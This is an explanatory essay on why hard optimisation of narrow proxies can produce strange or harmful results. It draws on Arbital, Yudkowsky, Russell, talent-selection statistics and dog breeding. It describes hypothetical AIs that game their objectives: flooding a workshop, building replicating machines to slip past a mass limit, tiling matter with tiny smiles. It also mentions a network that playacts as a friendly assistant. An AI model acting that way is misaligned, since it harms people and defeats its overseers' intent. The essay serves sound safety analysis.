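# Why hard optimisation can give alien-seeming results: the argument, the evidence and the objections

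## What does it mean to call an optimised result alien?

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores best on some measure. Engineers and natural selection both optimise, though only engineers do so on purpose, and optimisation produces almost every modern AI system. According to one argument in AI safety, which has several versions, searching hard for the best score on a narrow measure tends to produce results that look strange to people, and this should worry anyone who builds powerful AI.

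Someone who wants to open a jar with a stuck lid will try hot water, a rubber glove, or perhaps a knife under the rim. A stick of dynamite would open it too. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), uses dynamite as an example of an option that never comes to mind. But a machine that ranked methods only by speed would rank dynamite very high, because destroying the jam would not affect the ranking.

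### The terms

An *objective* is the score that a search or training process is meant to raise. For the jar, it is speed of opening. The owner also wants edible jam and an intact kitchen, so speed is only a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what people want but only partly matches it. *Search* means any process that compares candidates by their score and keeps the better ones.

The simplest kind of optimisation is selection, which means drawing a batch of candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, points out that a single pass is just a filter with limited power, while natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the process.

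Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, keeps no such batch. It holds one set of weights (the network's adjustable numbers), works out which small change would most improve the score on a sample of data, makes the change and repeats. *Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists gradient descent as a selective process, but a commenter objects that nothing competes and nothing gets culled. Another replies that each update in effect picks one small step out of all the possible ones. That reply is good enough for treating gradient descent as search here, since better-scoring weights do replace worse ones. The objection still matters, because a process that moves in small steps from its starting place can miss things that a varied pool of candidates would have found at once.

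In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Early choices change which options come later, so the candidates are whole courses of action. Planning happens while the system is in use. A chess program, for example, tries many moves in a model of the game, scores the positions that follow and plays the best move. Demski notes that such a planner can do only as well as its model.

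Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* calls this kind of planning "direct" optimisation and contrasts it with "amortised" optimisation, where a system evaluates a fixed function that it learned earlier. A trained network may therefore run no search when it answers, even though an enormous search shaped the answer beforehand. *Optimisation* warns that people who overlook that earlier search will underestimate how much computation went into finding the behaviour.

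*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scores. It is measured by how far the search moves the results from what would have appeared without it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested measuring it in bits. If, with no optimiser at work, a share *p* of all outcomes would rank at least as high as the one achieved, the optimisation power is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 corresponds to 10 bits, and one in the top millionth to about 20.

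Whether a highly optimised result counts as strange depends on the baseline. In Yudkowsky's example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Shakespeare's plays therefore carry a huge number of bits when measured against random letters, yet they are clearly human, so high optimisation power does not by itself make a thing strange. A measure of strangeness has to use the *human prior* as its baseline, meaning the distribution of solutions that people, or a model imitating people, would produce without further search. (*Towards Measures of Optimisation* builds a default distribution of this general sort into its setup.) A result is *alien-seeming* when it is improbable under the human prior or hard for people to explain, though it may still be harmless.

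### Four senses of "alien"

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) finds that writers on AI use "alien" for several different properties. Four senses are worth distinguishing for optimised results, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Alien" sometimes describes a solution that is unfamiliar but works. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for research ideas that are coherent given the literature but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. Once somebody writes such an idea down, other scientists can read and test it like any other.

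The dynamite is alien in a different way. Anyone can see how it works, but it exploits the objective by scoring well in a way that the person who set the objective would reject.

A third use of "alien" is for mechanisms that people cannot explain. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) discuss adversarial examples, which are images altered too subtly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. They cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that people cannot see. On that reading, the classifier follows a regular procedure that differs from a human one. Pierucci and colleagues go further, proposing that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers could locate such a distinction inside the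 model, alter it and measure the effects, and still be unable to put into words what it distinguishes. Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that an idealised model has more possible distinctions than finite descriptions can pick out, but they write that whether trained models use the extra ones is an empirical question.

Last, "alien" can describe a motive unlike human motives. Pierucci and colleagues report that Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss the "Shoggoth" view. On this view, the network underneath a chatbot is an agent in its own right that playacts the friendly assistant, and its psychology could be "alien or inscrutable". Marks and his co-authors treat this as a hypothesis at one extreme of a spectrum.

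A system can be alien in one of these senses but not another. A classifier might label every photograph as a person would, but by a process nobody can follow; Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call it outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls talk of "alien intelligence" in language models an almost complete dodge of the philosophical questions, and a return to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. That criticism is fair against loose use of the word, but it has much less force against a claim that specifies whether the solution, the mechanism or the motive is alien.

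### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An objective captures only part of what people expect of a good result.
2. Many different candidates score well on it.
3. Few of those candidates resemble anything that people would propose.
4. A stronger search reaches more of them.
5. So a strong search tends to return results that look strange to people.

Arbital's standard illustration is an AI with the objective of producing smiles. Happy people smile, so making people happy scores something. Regular doses of heroin score more. Turning all available matter into molecule-sized smiley faces scores more than either, because the objective contains nothing about the size of a smile and small ones fit in greater numbers. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that optimisers often push variables missing from the objective to extreme values.)

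Most practical tasks have many candidates that score well, but some do not. A request for the sum of two numbers, for example, has only one right answer, and more search will not make that answer strange.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that few high-scoring solutions look human. Counting them cannot settle the matter, partly because there is rarely an agreed way to count and partly because a search does not sample them evenly. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, models training with two components: a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that it produces behaviour that gets it selected, and implicit priors make some patterns more likely than others from the start. If the priors favour human-like patterns, the search may find human-looking solutions first and never need to look further.

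Artiles and colleagues offer something close to a direct test, in one small domain. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas and scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three. One score, coherence, comes from a model trained on real papers and is high when the ideas could plausibly sit together in a single paper. The other, unavailability, is high when no existing community of authors seems placed to come up with the combination. The ranking is a weighted sum of the two, after putting both on a common scale:

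$$F_\beta = (1-\beta)\, z_{\text{coherence}} + \beta\, z_{\text{unavailability}}$$

With β at 0.7, the top 300 combinations were more varied than the sets that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same list. Human experts rated the resulting ideas about as highly as the stronger model's. A version of the scoring built only on pre-2025 data selected less than 1% of the combinations, but picked those that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. When the scoring gave weight to unavailability, the rate for strictly novel combinations was 3.24 times chance.

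A search can therefore find some sound ideas that people in a field would be unlikely to propose. But this search found them because its objective rewarded distance from the human prior. When β is 0 and only coherence counts, the same procedure selects the most paper-like combinations available. This is probably because a coherence score learned from human papers is itself close to a human prior, so increasing it leads towards typical combinations. The argument needs an objective that doesn't depend on whether a result looks human, such as how fast a jar is opened, rather than a score for resembling what people write.

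In everyday cases, it is easy to accept that a stronger search reaches more of the candidates. Someone who stops at the first method that opens a jar will rarely get as far as considering dynamite. How quickly results become strange as optimisation pressure rises is a harder question, which the jar example can't answer.

The argument so far doesn't show that strange results are dangerous. That would take further premises about what the result does to people and whether they can notice and stop it in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes part of this case in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He describes AI as, to a first approximation, the product of repeating one straightforward optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power. Because this process differs so much from the one behind human intelligence, he argues, nobody can assume that the product keeps to human principles by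 default or generalises from them as a person would. This argument supports caution, but not a prediction that the system will violate those principles, let alone the stronger claim, which some writers make, that its motives will be alien too.

*Optimization & AI Risk*, a short exploratory post on LessWrong, makes the bolder claim that too much optimisation is generally bad, even in the service of one's own goals. Its example is a superintelligent genie that, if asked to keep you safe, will probably lock you in a white room with soft walls. A footnote grants that the fault may lie at least partly in a badly specified goal rather than in optimisation itself. This point deserves more prominence, because if the goal is at fault, strangeness is at most a symptom, and a strange result on a well-chosen objective is a discovery.

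### Why the results take people by surprise

Dynamite is an obvious answer to the literal question, but Arbital suggests that nobody thinks of it because people search only among options they would accept. They look for ways of reaching a goal that they also like on other grounds, and don't waste effort on the rest. This suggestion draws on Yudkowsky's disputes with AI researchers over proposed goals. A second filter removes options that break the usual patterns of experience, such as the pattern that tiny molecular objects solve very few problems.

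The entry considers an objection to its own argument. Chess players easily look for their opponent's best move, even though they don't want it played. If people could search only among options they like, they couldn't play chess. The entry's answer is that seeing the board from the other side takes a deliberate mental step, which someone with warm feelings about an AI may fail to take. Even people who do take it have practised only with familiar motives. They can imagine an opponent who wants to win or an enemy driven by hatred, but our ancestors never had to deal with anyone who wanted the largest possible number of microscopic smiles.

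People also often argue that a system maximising some objective will carry out plan A by showing only that plan A scores better than doing nothing. This is a mistake, because they need to show that no other plan scores higher. At a conference in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses, which he thought would motivate art and science. It might do so a little, but Yudkowsky replied that the system could do better by building devices that emit an encrypted stream of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. The stream looks like noise until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing, which counts as an enormous gain.

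Arbital acknowledges that all this is psychologising, and it calls its own historical cases "alleged". But independent research on how people think about possibilities fits its account fairly well. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) studied which possibilities people entertain without reflection. Its significance statement reports a default bias toward treating immoral or irrational actions as impossible, which weakens when people deliberate. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019), a review of work across the cognitive sciences, concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. These two conditions closely match Arbital's two filters. Since deliberation weakens the bias, people can presumably learn to look for the dynamite, but these findings concern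 ordinary human actions and are little evidence of how well anyone would do with microscopic smiles.

### Uneven ability is not low ability

So strangeness depends partly on the observer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, whoever "we" happen to be, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. In this sense, dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either.

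They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are endlessly many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so they reject a single scale that ranks machines below, level with or above humans. A strange intelligence can beat people at one task and fail at another that any child could manage, sometimes within the same domain. A system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot but may still be highly capable, just as people who fall for optical illusions are. Equally, enthusiasts cannot infer that a system has broad ability from its high score on an IQ test.

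Their explanation for the unevenness, however, is that AI systems differ from people in architecture, environment and goals. Hard search plays little part in this explanation, and a lightly trained system could be just as strange. The strawberry and poodle examples therefore do not by themselves support the argument about optimisation pressure. They would support it only if the strangeness grew as the search got stronger.

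## What does selecting people for one skill show about machine search?

Universities, employers and sports clubs search for people by testing large numbers of candidates and keeping the few who score best. This is a convenient place to check whether stronger searches produce stranger results. The person who scores best on one narrow test in a huge pool is often unusual in other ways too. A machine can search a far wider pool, with many candidates that resemble no person at all, so by this argument its winners should be stranger still.

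The comparison works only if people selected for a single skill tend to be odd in other respects, and if choosing among humans is enough like training a neural network for the lesson to transfer. Both assumptions are doubtful, though the statistics of extreme scores support part of the argument.

### The best of a million

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), a post on LessWrong, points out that the extremes of two related traits rarely meet in the same person. Height helps at basketball, yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average player in the NBA, the top professional league, and don't play in it. The players with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the very best players of their time. The richest people tend to be clever, perhaps 3 or 4 standard deviations above average by Lewis's rough estimate, but their wealth is much further out than that.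 (The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual unit of spread. About two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average on a trait that follows a bell curve.)

Perhaps too much of a useful trait does harm. A very tall player may be less agile, and a player who works mostly on the serve may neglect the rest of the game. Lewis thinks hidden drawbacks like these are common but doubts they explain every case, because the pattern appears almost everywhere. For instance, the fastest runners aren't the best footballers, and the smartest parents don't have the smartest children.

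His general explanation is geometric. On a scatter plot of two correlated traits, the points form an ellipse. The ends of an ellipse are rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest one. A tighter correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but its ends stay rounded.

Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and count equally. Among ten people who are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence, the most conscientious is likely to be only about 1.5 SD above the mean in conscientiousness, because the group is so small. Many more people are at 3 SD in intelligence, around 500 by Lewis's count, and the most conscientious of them should be about 3 SD above the mean. Adding the two traits gives roughly 5.5 for the best of the ten and 6 for the best of the 500. The richest person therefore probably comes from the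 larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though higher intelligence never reduces wealth in this model.

The same reasoning gives numbers for a contest of any size. If a skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a formula for the expected score of the best of *n* people, in SDs above the mean:

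$$E(n) \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

For a million people this comes to 4.87. A companion formula gives a spread of about 0.25 SD for the winning score, so the winner will usually score between 4.6 and 5.1.

Now take a second trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the skill. When both traits are normally distributed, the expected score on the second is the correlation multiplied by the score on the first:

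$$0.5 \times 4.87 \approx 2.43$$

A score of 2.43 is still impressive, but about 7,500 of the million people would beat it. (Lewis does a similar sum, in which +4 SD on one trait leads to an expected +2 SD on the other, but he calls the 0.5 an R-squared. It is the correlation itself, which means that one trait accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other and not half.)

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a set of statistical notes by the writer Gwern, gives an expected best score of about 6.45 for a pool of ten billion. The other figures below follow from the formula and the correlation of 0.5.

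| People in the pool | Bits of selection | Expected best score (SD) | Expected score on the second trait (SD) | Share of people above that second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1 in 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1 in 130 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 33 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,600 |

The gap between the two scores widens from 1.6 SD to 3.2 SD as the pool grows, and in that sense a stronger search picks a more lopsided person. But the effect grows slowly, because making the pool 10,000 times larger adds only about 1.6 SD to the winning score. Gwern also notes that, unless the two traits are perfectly correlated, the person who scores highest on one becomes less likely to score highest on the other as the pool grows.

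In this model, though, the winner is lopsided but not strange. They are above average on the second trait, though by less than on the selected skill. On a trait uncorrelated with the skill, their expected score is zero, the average, whatever the size of the pool. So the best of ten billion people at mental arithmetic should, in this model, have quite an ordinary shoe size and temper.

Selection for one skill therefore shifts only the traits related to that skill, and it shifts each of them less when more traits contribute. If *k* independent traits contribute equally, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the total. With two traits, as in Lewis's model, the winner among a million people should be about 3.4 SD above the mean on both. With 25 traits, the winner should be about 1 SD above the mean on each, and with 100, only half an SD. The best person at a skill that depends on many traits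 can therefore be unremarkable in everything except the skill itself.

The model also leaves out the ways one success can cause another. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026) calculates that if the elite in each of two independent fields numbers 100,000 people worldwide, about one person should belong to both. The post estimates the real number at around 50 and explains the excess by careers like Arnold Schwarzenegger's, where bodybuilding titles led to films and the films helped make him a governor. It is a weak source, since LessWrong automatically rejected it under its ban on text written with language models, and the count depends on picking the fields after seeing the people. Even so, correlations measured among ordinary people can understate how often extremes occur together when one helps cause the other.

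### Athletes' bodies

Sport provides the best measurements. In *Morphological evolution of athletes over the 20th century*, Norton and Olds (2001) collected the heights and weights of elite athletes from as far back as records allowed. They call sport "Darwinian" and report that over the century it became harder to find athletes of the size and shape needed at the highest level.

The journalist David Epstein describes their results in his book *The Sports Gene*, in a passage that the blog Isegoria quotes. Early in the twentieth century, top athletes from every sport clustered around an average physique, which coaches then favoured. By the end of the century, physiques differed widely between sports. The average elite shot putter was 2.5 inches taller and 130 pounds heavier than the average international high jumper. Elite distance runners, divers, figure skaters and gymnasts have been getting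 shorter compared with humanity as a whole.

The athletes' records fit the argument about search fairly well. Coaches thought a good athlete should have an average build, so that belief acted as a human prior. Winners' builds moved away from the average, and in different directions, because each sport sets a different objective. But the records can't easily separate the effect of a stronger search from that of a better-informed one. Some of the change may have come from coaches giving up a mistaken belief, which would have changed the results even with no more candidates to choose from.

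People in general grew taller and heavier over the same period, so Sedeaud and colleagues (2014) compared professionals in American baseball, football, ice hockey and basketball with the US population over more than a century. The general increase in body size doesn't seem to explain all of the change in athletes. *Body Composition Profile of World-Class Male Water Polo Players* (2026) cites long-run analyses in which body size increased faster among athletes in many sports than among the public. But training and diet change bodies too. Nobody can train to be taller, so a difference in height is fairly clean evidence of selection, but a difference of 130 pounds is not, because a shot putter gains a good part of that weight through training and diet.

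Stronger selection in sport has not produced ever more extreme bodies either. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* reports that body measurements in basketball and in track and field vary less as the level of performance rises, with the best athletes clustered within optimal ranges of height or body mass index. Each event involves a trade-off between several physical requirements, and past a certain point more height or weight hurts performance more than it helps. The review also finds that growth in athletes' size has levelled off, and suggests that selection has probably exhausted the pool of suitable people.

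Elite athletes in one event look unlike the public but much like each other. If an objective has an optimum at a moderate value, a stronger search converges on that optimum rather than producing ever more bizarre results. The jar from the last section has no such optimum, because a score for speed alone never penalises a bigger explosion.

These studies also measured only traits that plausibly affect the score, which is partly why Norton and Olds chose height and mass. *The Shape of Success* (2025), a review of elite athletes' body types, links a muscular build to faster sprinting and a higher fatness rating to lower vertical jumps. Such findings don't show whether selection also makes athletes odd in traits unrelated to their sport. The correlated-traits model predicts that it would not.

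### Mental skills

The evidence for mental skills is much thinner, although they are closer to what people want from AI. Lewis makes two rough comparisons. If Bill Gates, whom he takes as the richest man in America, is about 4 SD above the mean in intelligence, then tens of thousands of Americans are roughly as clever. Members of high-IQ societies seem to have fairly modest achievements, though Lewis distrusts this second comparison because the people who join may not be typical of high scorers. Intelligence tests also stop distinguishing between people near the top, which makes the extremes hard to study.

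In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the writer Scott Alexander discusses Lewis's point using graphs of real scores. The person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip, but he comes close. Reading and writing scores are less closely correlated than arm and grip strength. The best reader doesn't get the best writing score, which is evidence of regression towards the average but doesn't show that good readers are peculiar.

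The popular belief that geniuses are eccentric should be tested against a comparison group, but it rarely is. If someone measures a hundred unrelated traits in an ordinary person, four or five will lie more than 2 SD from the mean by chance alone. Anyone who examines a chess champion closely enough will therefore find a few oddities. These make better stories than the oddities of the champion's neighbour, but an equally close examination of the neighbour would find about as many.

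Selection can even create patterns that don't exist in the population. A commenter on Lewis's post describes Berkson's paradox, using the SAT, the American college admissions test, as an example. When an institution admits people on the total of two scores, those it admits with a low score on one must have a high score on the other. Mathematical and verbal SAT scores rise together in the population, but within a single school they are negatively correlated, because schools tend to take students with similar totals. A visitor to such a school might conclude that mathematical talent damages verbal ability. Some of the supposed strangeness of highly selected people could arise this way, without any trait affecting another.

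The evidence for the comparison is therefore weaker than it first appears. Strong selection on bodies produces unusual bodies, but there is no equally good evidence that strong selection on a mental skill produces minds that are unusual beyond that skill and whatever contributes to it.

### The student who trains only for contests

A better-known comparison between people and models is about practice. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, tries to explain why models do so well on hard tests but make elementary mistakes. He gives the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains.

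Sutskever asks Patel to imagine two students. One decides to become the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving all the problems and memorising all the proof techniques. The other finds competitive programming interesting, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever says that models are like the first student, "but even more", because developers collect every contest problem ever set, generate variations, and train models on all of them. He thinks it is unsurprising that a skill learned through so much preparation fails to carry over to other work.

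The specialist student, though, was an ordinary candidate who became a champion at one thing through practice, whereas the million-person contest relied purely on selecting an unusual mind from a large pool.

Lewis's model still helps to explain why practice makes the score less informative. Suppose a contest result depends on general ability and hours of practice. Of two students with equal results, the one who practised less probably has more ability. The result is a good guide to ability when everyone practises about the same amount, but a poor one when some candidates have practised a hundred times as much as others. Choosing by contest results then selects many people who are good at little besides contests. Sutskever suspects that something similar happens in AI, where developers take inspiration from well-known tests, perhaps without meaning to, when they design reinforcement learning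 tasks. The models then do better on those tests than in ordinary use.

Patel asks what the talented student had been doing before the 100 hours. He suggests that pretraining may do the same job for a model, if that is where its general knowledge comes from. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of mostly human text. Sutskever answers that the student has "it", a quality he saw in a fellow undergraduate. He grants that pretraining has something in common with childhood and with evolution, but thinks it has no close human counterpart. By 15, a person has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply. His analogy is therefore incomplete, because he can't match whatever makes the talented student good to anything in how a model is made.

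Sutskever's story is also more about narrowness than about alien behaviour. Most teachers have met a student who prepares only for the exam, and such a student is easy to understand. If models were only narrow in this way, their failures would be disappointing but familiar. His own example of a model that alternates between the same two bugs is stranger than anything the specialist would do, and the analogy doesn't explain it.

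### The ceiling on choosing people

Selecting people can't find anyone better than the best person alive, a limit that training doesn't have. In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers how to find collaborators for an extremely hard project. He counts selection in bits, as Yudkowsky does, so each bit halves the number of people who qualify. About 34 bits would narrow the world's population, which he rounds up to ten billion, to one person. For the actual population of around 8 billion, the figure is closer to 33.

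Selection reaches its limit sooner when a job needs several skills. If the skills are independent and the employer wants someone above the median in each, every extra skill doubles the number of people to test. Ten skills require about a thousand candidates, and 33 would require all of humanity. Real skills are correlated, which reduces the number, but Wentworth expects it to keep growing exponentially unless the correlations strengthen rapidly as the list gets longer. Training scales much better in principle, because teaching two skills takes roughly the sum of the times needed to teach each.

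He argues that institutions nevertheless do so little systematic training because they need a test of whether the training works to do it well, and once they have the test, it is usually cheaper to use it to select people.

Selecting among people, even with all 33 bits, always yields a human being, which is important for the comparison with machines. Every candidate already has a human body, a brain that grew from human genes and, almost always, a childhood among other people, so the search doesn't have to find these things.

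Selecting the world's best chess player from all of humanity takes about 33 bits. The same amount of selection applied to random typing gets only one particular seven-letter string, such as "octopus", because the 26 letters of the alphabet can form just over 8 billion such strings. The chess player is a far more impressive result because nearly everything that makes that person remarkable was already present in the human population.

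As with Shakespeare and the shuffled letters, the number of bits of selection means little without the baseline. This weakens the inference from people to machines, which treats the machine's pool as a larger version of the human one, because a pool's contents matter more than its size. A company that generates a million answers with a model that imitates people, and keeps the highest-scoring one, is choosing from a pool much like a crowd of people. If an engineer instead searches over arbitrary arrangements of electronic components, hardly any candidate will look like a human design, and the winner may look odd after a few bits of selection.

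Gradient descent keeps changing one candidate, as practice changes a student, rather than choosing from a fixed pool, so Wentworth's ceiling does not apply to it. This makes selecting people a poor guide to how far a trained system could differ from people.

### Breeding

Breeders get past the ceiling by using the best animals as parents. If they keep the top tenth of each generation, which averages about 1.75 SD above the mean, and the offspring inherit half of this advantage, the mean rises by nearly 0.9 SD per generation. After eight generations the average animal is about 7 SD above the original mean, higher than the best animal expected among ten billion of the original population. In real herds, progress slows as useful variation runs low, but breeders do reach forms that no search of the founding stock would have found, such as the pug, which descends from wolves.

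Traits that share genes with the target change along with it, and over many generations a small correlation can add up to a large change. Broiler chickens selected for fast growth are prone to leg and heart trouble, and fertility has tended to fall in dairy cows as milk yields have risen. Bulldogs and pugs have difficulty breathing because of the shape that breeders wanted. An athlete's body mass helps the athlete win, but these side effects don't help the animal get selected. They harm traits that the breeders' score left out or gave too little weight.

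Contributors to LessWrong have debated whether breeding is also the best model of gradient descent. Some prefer it to the more usual comparison with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. An AI developer, like a breeder and unlike nature, chooses what to reward and in what environment. On this model, dogs are the obvious precedent, and a fairly encouraging one. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people deliberately selected for aggression.

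One supporter argues that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the range of behaviour that humans show now. The method might plausibly fail only at abilities far beyond today's. Another supporter argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding, because it works out each improvement directly instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. A network can also learn a concept as complicated as "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome contains. The same writer concedes that a network may represent that concept without the concept guiding its behaviour.

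The main reply is an analogy with tigers, which are bright orange because the deer and antelope they hunt are poor at telling orange from green. Selection acted on how visible tigers were to their prey and not on how they look to humans, who find them gaudy. Those who make this reply argue that training likewise shapes a model only along the dimensions that developers measure, leaving it free to vary along all the others. Dog breeders had an advantage because they began with an animal whose main features were already fixed and could change it only so far in each generation. Proponents of the reply think neural networks are much less constrained.

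A critic of the reply disputes that the other dimensions vary freely. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions among those that fit the training examples, so the internal arrangements that would pass the tests are not all equally likely. Developers can also supply billions of examples of what they want, which no breeder could do. The defender accepts that networks tend towards simple functions but doubts that the tendency is strong enough to rely on. They disagree about what a network does in cases that its examples leave open, and evidence from dog breeding cannot settle that question.

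A more technical claim is that mutation followed by selection becomes equivalent to gradient descent when the steps are very small. This equivalence requires several simplifying assumptions. Sceptics think that without them, the two processes have little in common except that both make local improvements and involve some randomness.

I would not take much reassurance from the dogs, because breeders watched the whole animal. A breeder who selects for short legs also notices when a puppy bites and doesn't breed from it, so in practice the breeder selects for much more than short legs. An automated training process has no such check unless somebody adds one. But the claim that networks start out less constrained than dogs is weaker for language models than for systems that learn from nothing, because language models are pretrained on human text before they receive any reward.

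### Which parts carry over

The correlated-traits calculation carries over to machines most directly, because nothing in it is specific to people. Whenever a search keeps the highest scorers, they will do less well on whatever the score only partly measures than on the score itself, and the gap will widen as the search gets stronger. The exact figures apply only to a bell curve, and a machine's scores may follow a quite different distribution.

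We can't infer from the slight oddity of people selected for one skill that machines selected harder will be very odd. Among people, there is firm evidence of oddity only in traits that affect the score, and every winner is human because every candidate is. A machine search may well return something far stranger, but that depends on its candidates and starting point, which have no counterpart in a talent contest.

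Breeding is a closer match for training, because each generation builds on the last and can move outside the original range. It also gives a more specific prediction about where oddities will appear. They should be most common in traits that are linked to the score but that nobody checks, like the pug's airway, and less common where people inspect the results and reject what they dislike.

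## Why would a narrow objective push everything else to extremes?

The pug's airway is one case of a wider problem that Russell (2014) describes in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only some of them, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.

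Suppose a courier firm's software plans each day to fit in as many deliveries as possible, and the score leaves out the drivers' rest. Replacing an hour of rest with deliveries raises the score. This is as true of the last hour of rest as of the first, because rest has no value in the score however little of it remains. Optimisation can therefore push an omitted variable all the way to its limit. If the score gave rest even a small value that grew as rest became scarce, the software would stop cutting it at some point.

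Yudkowsky (2016) names this tendency in *Edge instantiation* and proposes a stronger form of it. He hypothesises that, for most objectives people might try to give an advanced AI, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks to people like a weird extreme. One of his examples is the molecule-sized smiley faces described earlier. The top-scoring collection of smiles will look strange, even though an object picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might not look strange.

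Yudkowsky also expects simple fixes to fail. In the main example in *Edge instantiation*, an AI's owner tells it to fill a cauldron, and the AI floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI stays within the limit by building a small machine that builds more machines, and these flood the workshop. Next, the owner sets the score at 1 for any cauldron holding at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing. But the AI can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, and refilling it repeatedly might raise the probability that it does from 99.9% to 99.99%, which still increases the expected score.

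The owner could instead build an AI that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. A flood and four buckets of water would both pass that test, so a flood is likely only if some other part of the AI favours it. Yudkowsky suggests that a routine for proposing plans might favour a flood for an irrelevant reason, such as saving disk space.

Neither writer says which variables a search will push. A search moves an omitted variable towards an extreme only if doing so helps raise the score. The colour of the courier's vans has no effect on deliveries, so it stays as it was or drifts at random. Exhausted drivers deliver fewer parcels, so a search scored only on parcels will still leave them some rest, though probably less than they would like. Russell's "often" allows for such cases. Yudkowsky's claim about most objectives seems to depend on nearly everything competing for the same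 matter, energy and space. That is more plausible for an AI that can rearrange a planet than for a program that plans delivery routes.

### Nine units and three uses

Someone has nine units of a resource to divide among three uses, *a*, *b* and *c*. The true value of a split is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each use therefore has diminishing returns, and going from one unit to two adds as much value as going from four to eight. The proxy counts only ln *a* + ln *b*. The search begins with seven units in *c* and keeps moving them to *a* and *b*.

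| *a* | *b* | *c* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 4.45 | 4.45 | 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 4.495 | 4.495 | 0.01 | 3.01 | −1.60 |

Moving a little from *c* to *a* adds value at a rate of 1/*a* and loses it at a rate of 1/*c*. While *c* is larger than *a*, the move helps, and the proxy is a good guide. At (3, 3, 3) the gain equals the loss, and true value reaches its peak. After that, every move does more harm than good but still raises the proxy. The last step in the table adds about 0.02 to the proxy and takes more than 2 from the true value. However far the search goes, the proxy never gets above about 3.01, while the true value falls without limit as *c* approaches zero. (Experiments on language models have found a similar rise and fall, which a later section covers.)

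The last split is bad, and it also seems alien because hardly anyone who valued all three uses would propose it. Someone who valued all three might well propose equal shares, which the same search reached earlier.

Now suppose *c* draws on a separate supply, not the nine units. The search ends with 4.5 units each for *a* and *b*, and *c* stays where it was. The proxy is as incomplete as before, but maximising it does no harm.

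### A general proof

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove results of this kind for a much wider class of cases. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* variables, each with a lowest possible value. A state's true value to people, *U*, and its cost, *C*, are both continuous and increase with every variable. Only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. A person gives a robot a proxy for *U* that increases with some of the variables and leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and in the long run raises the proxy as far as it will go.

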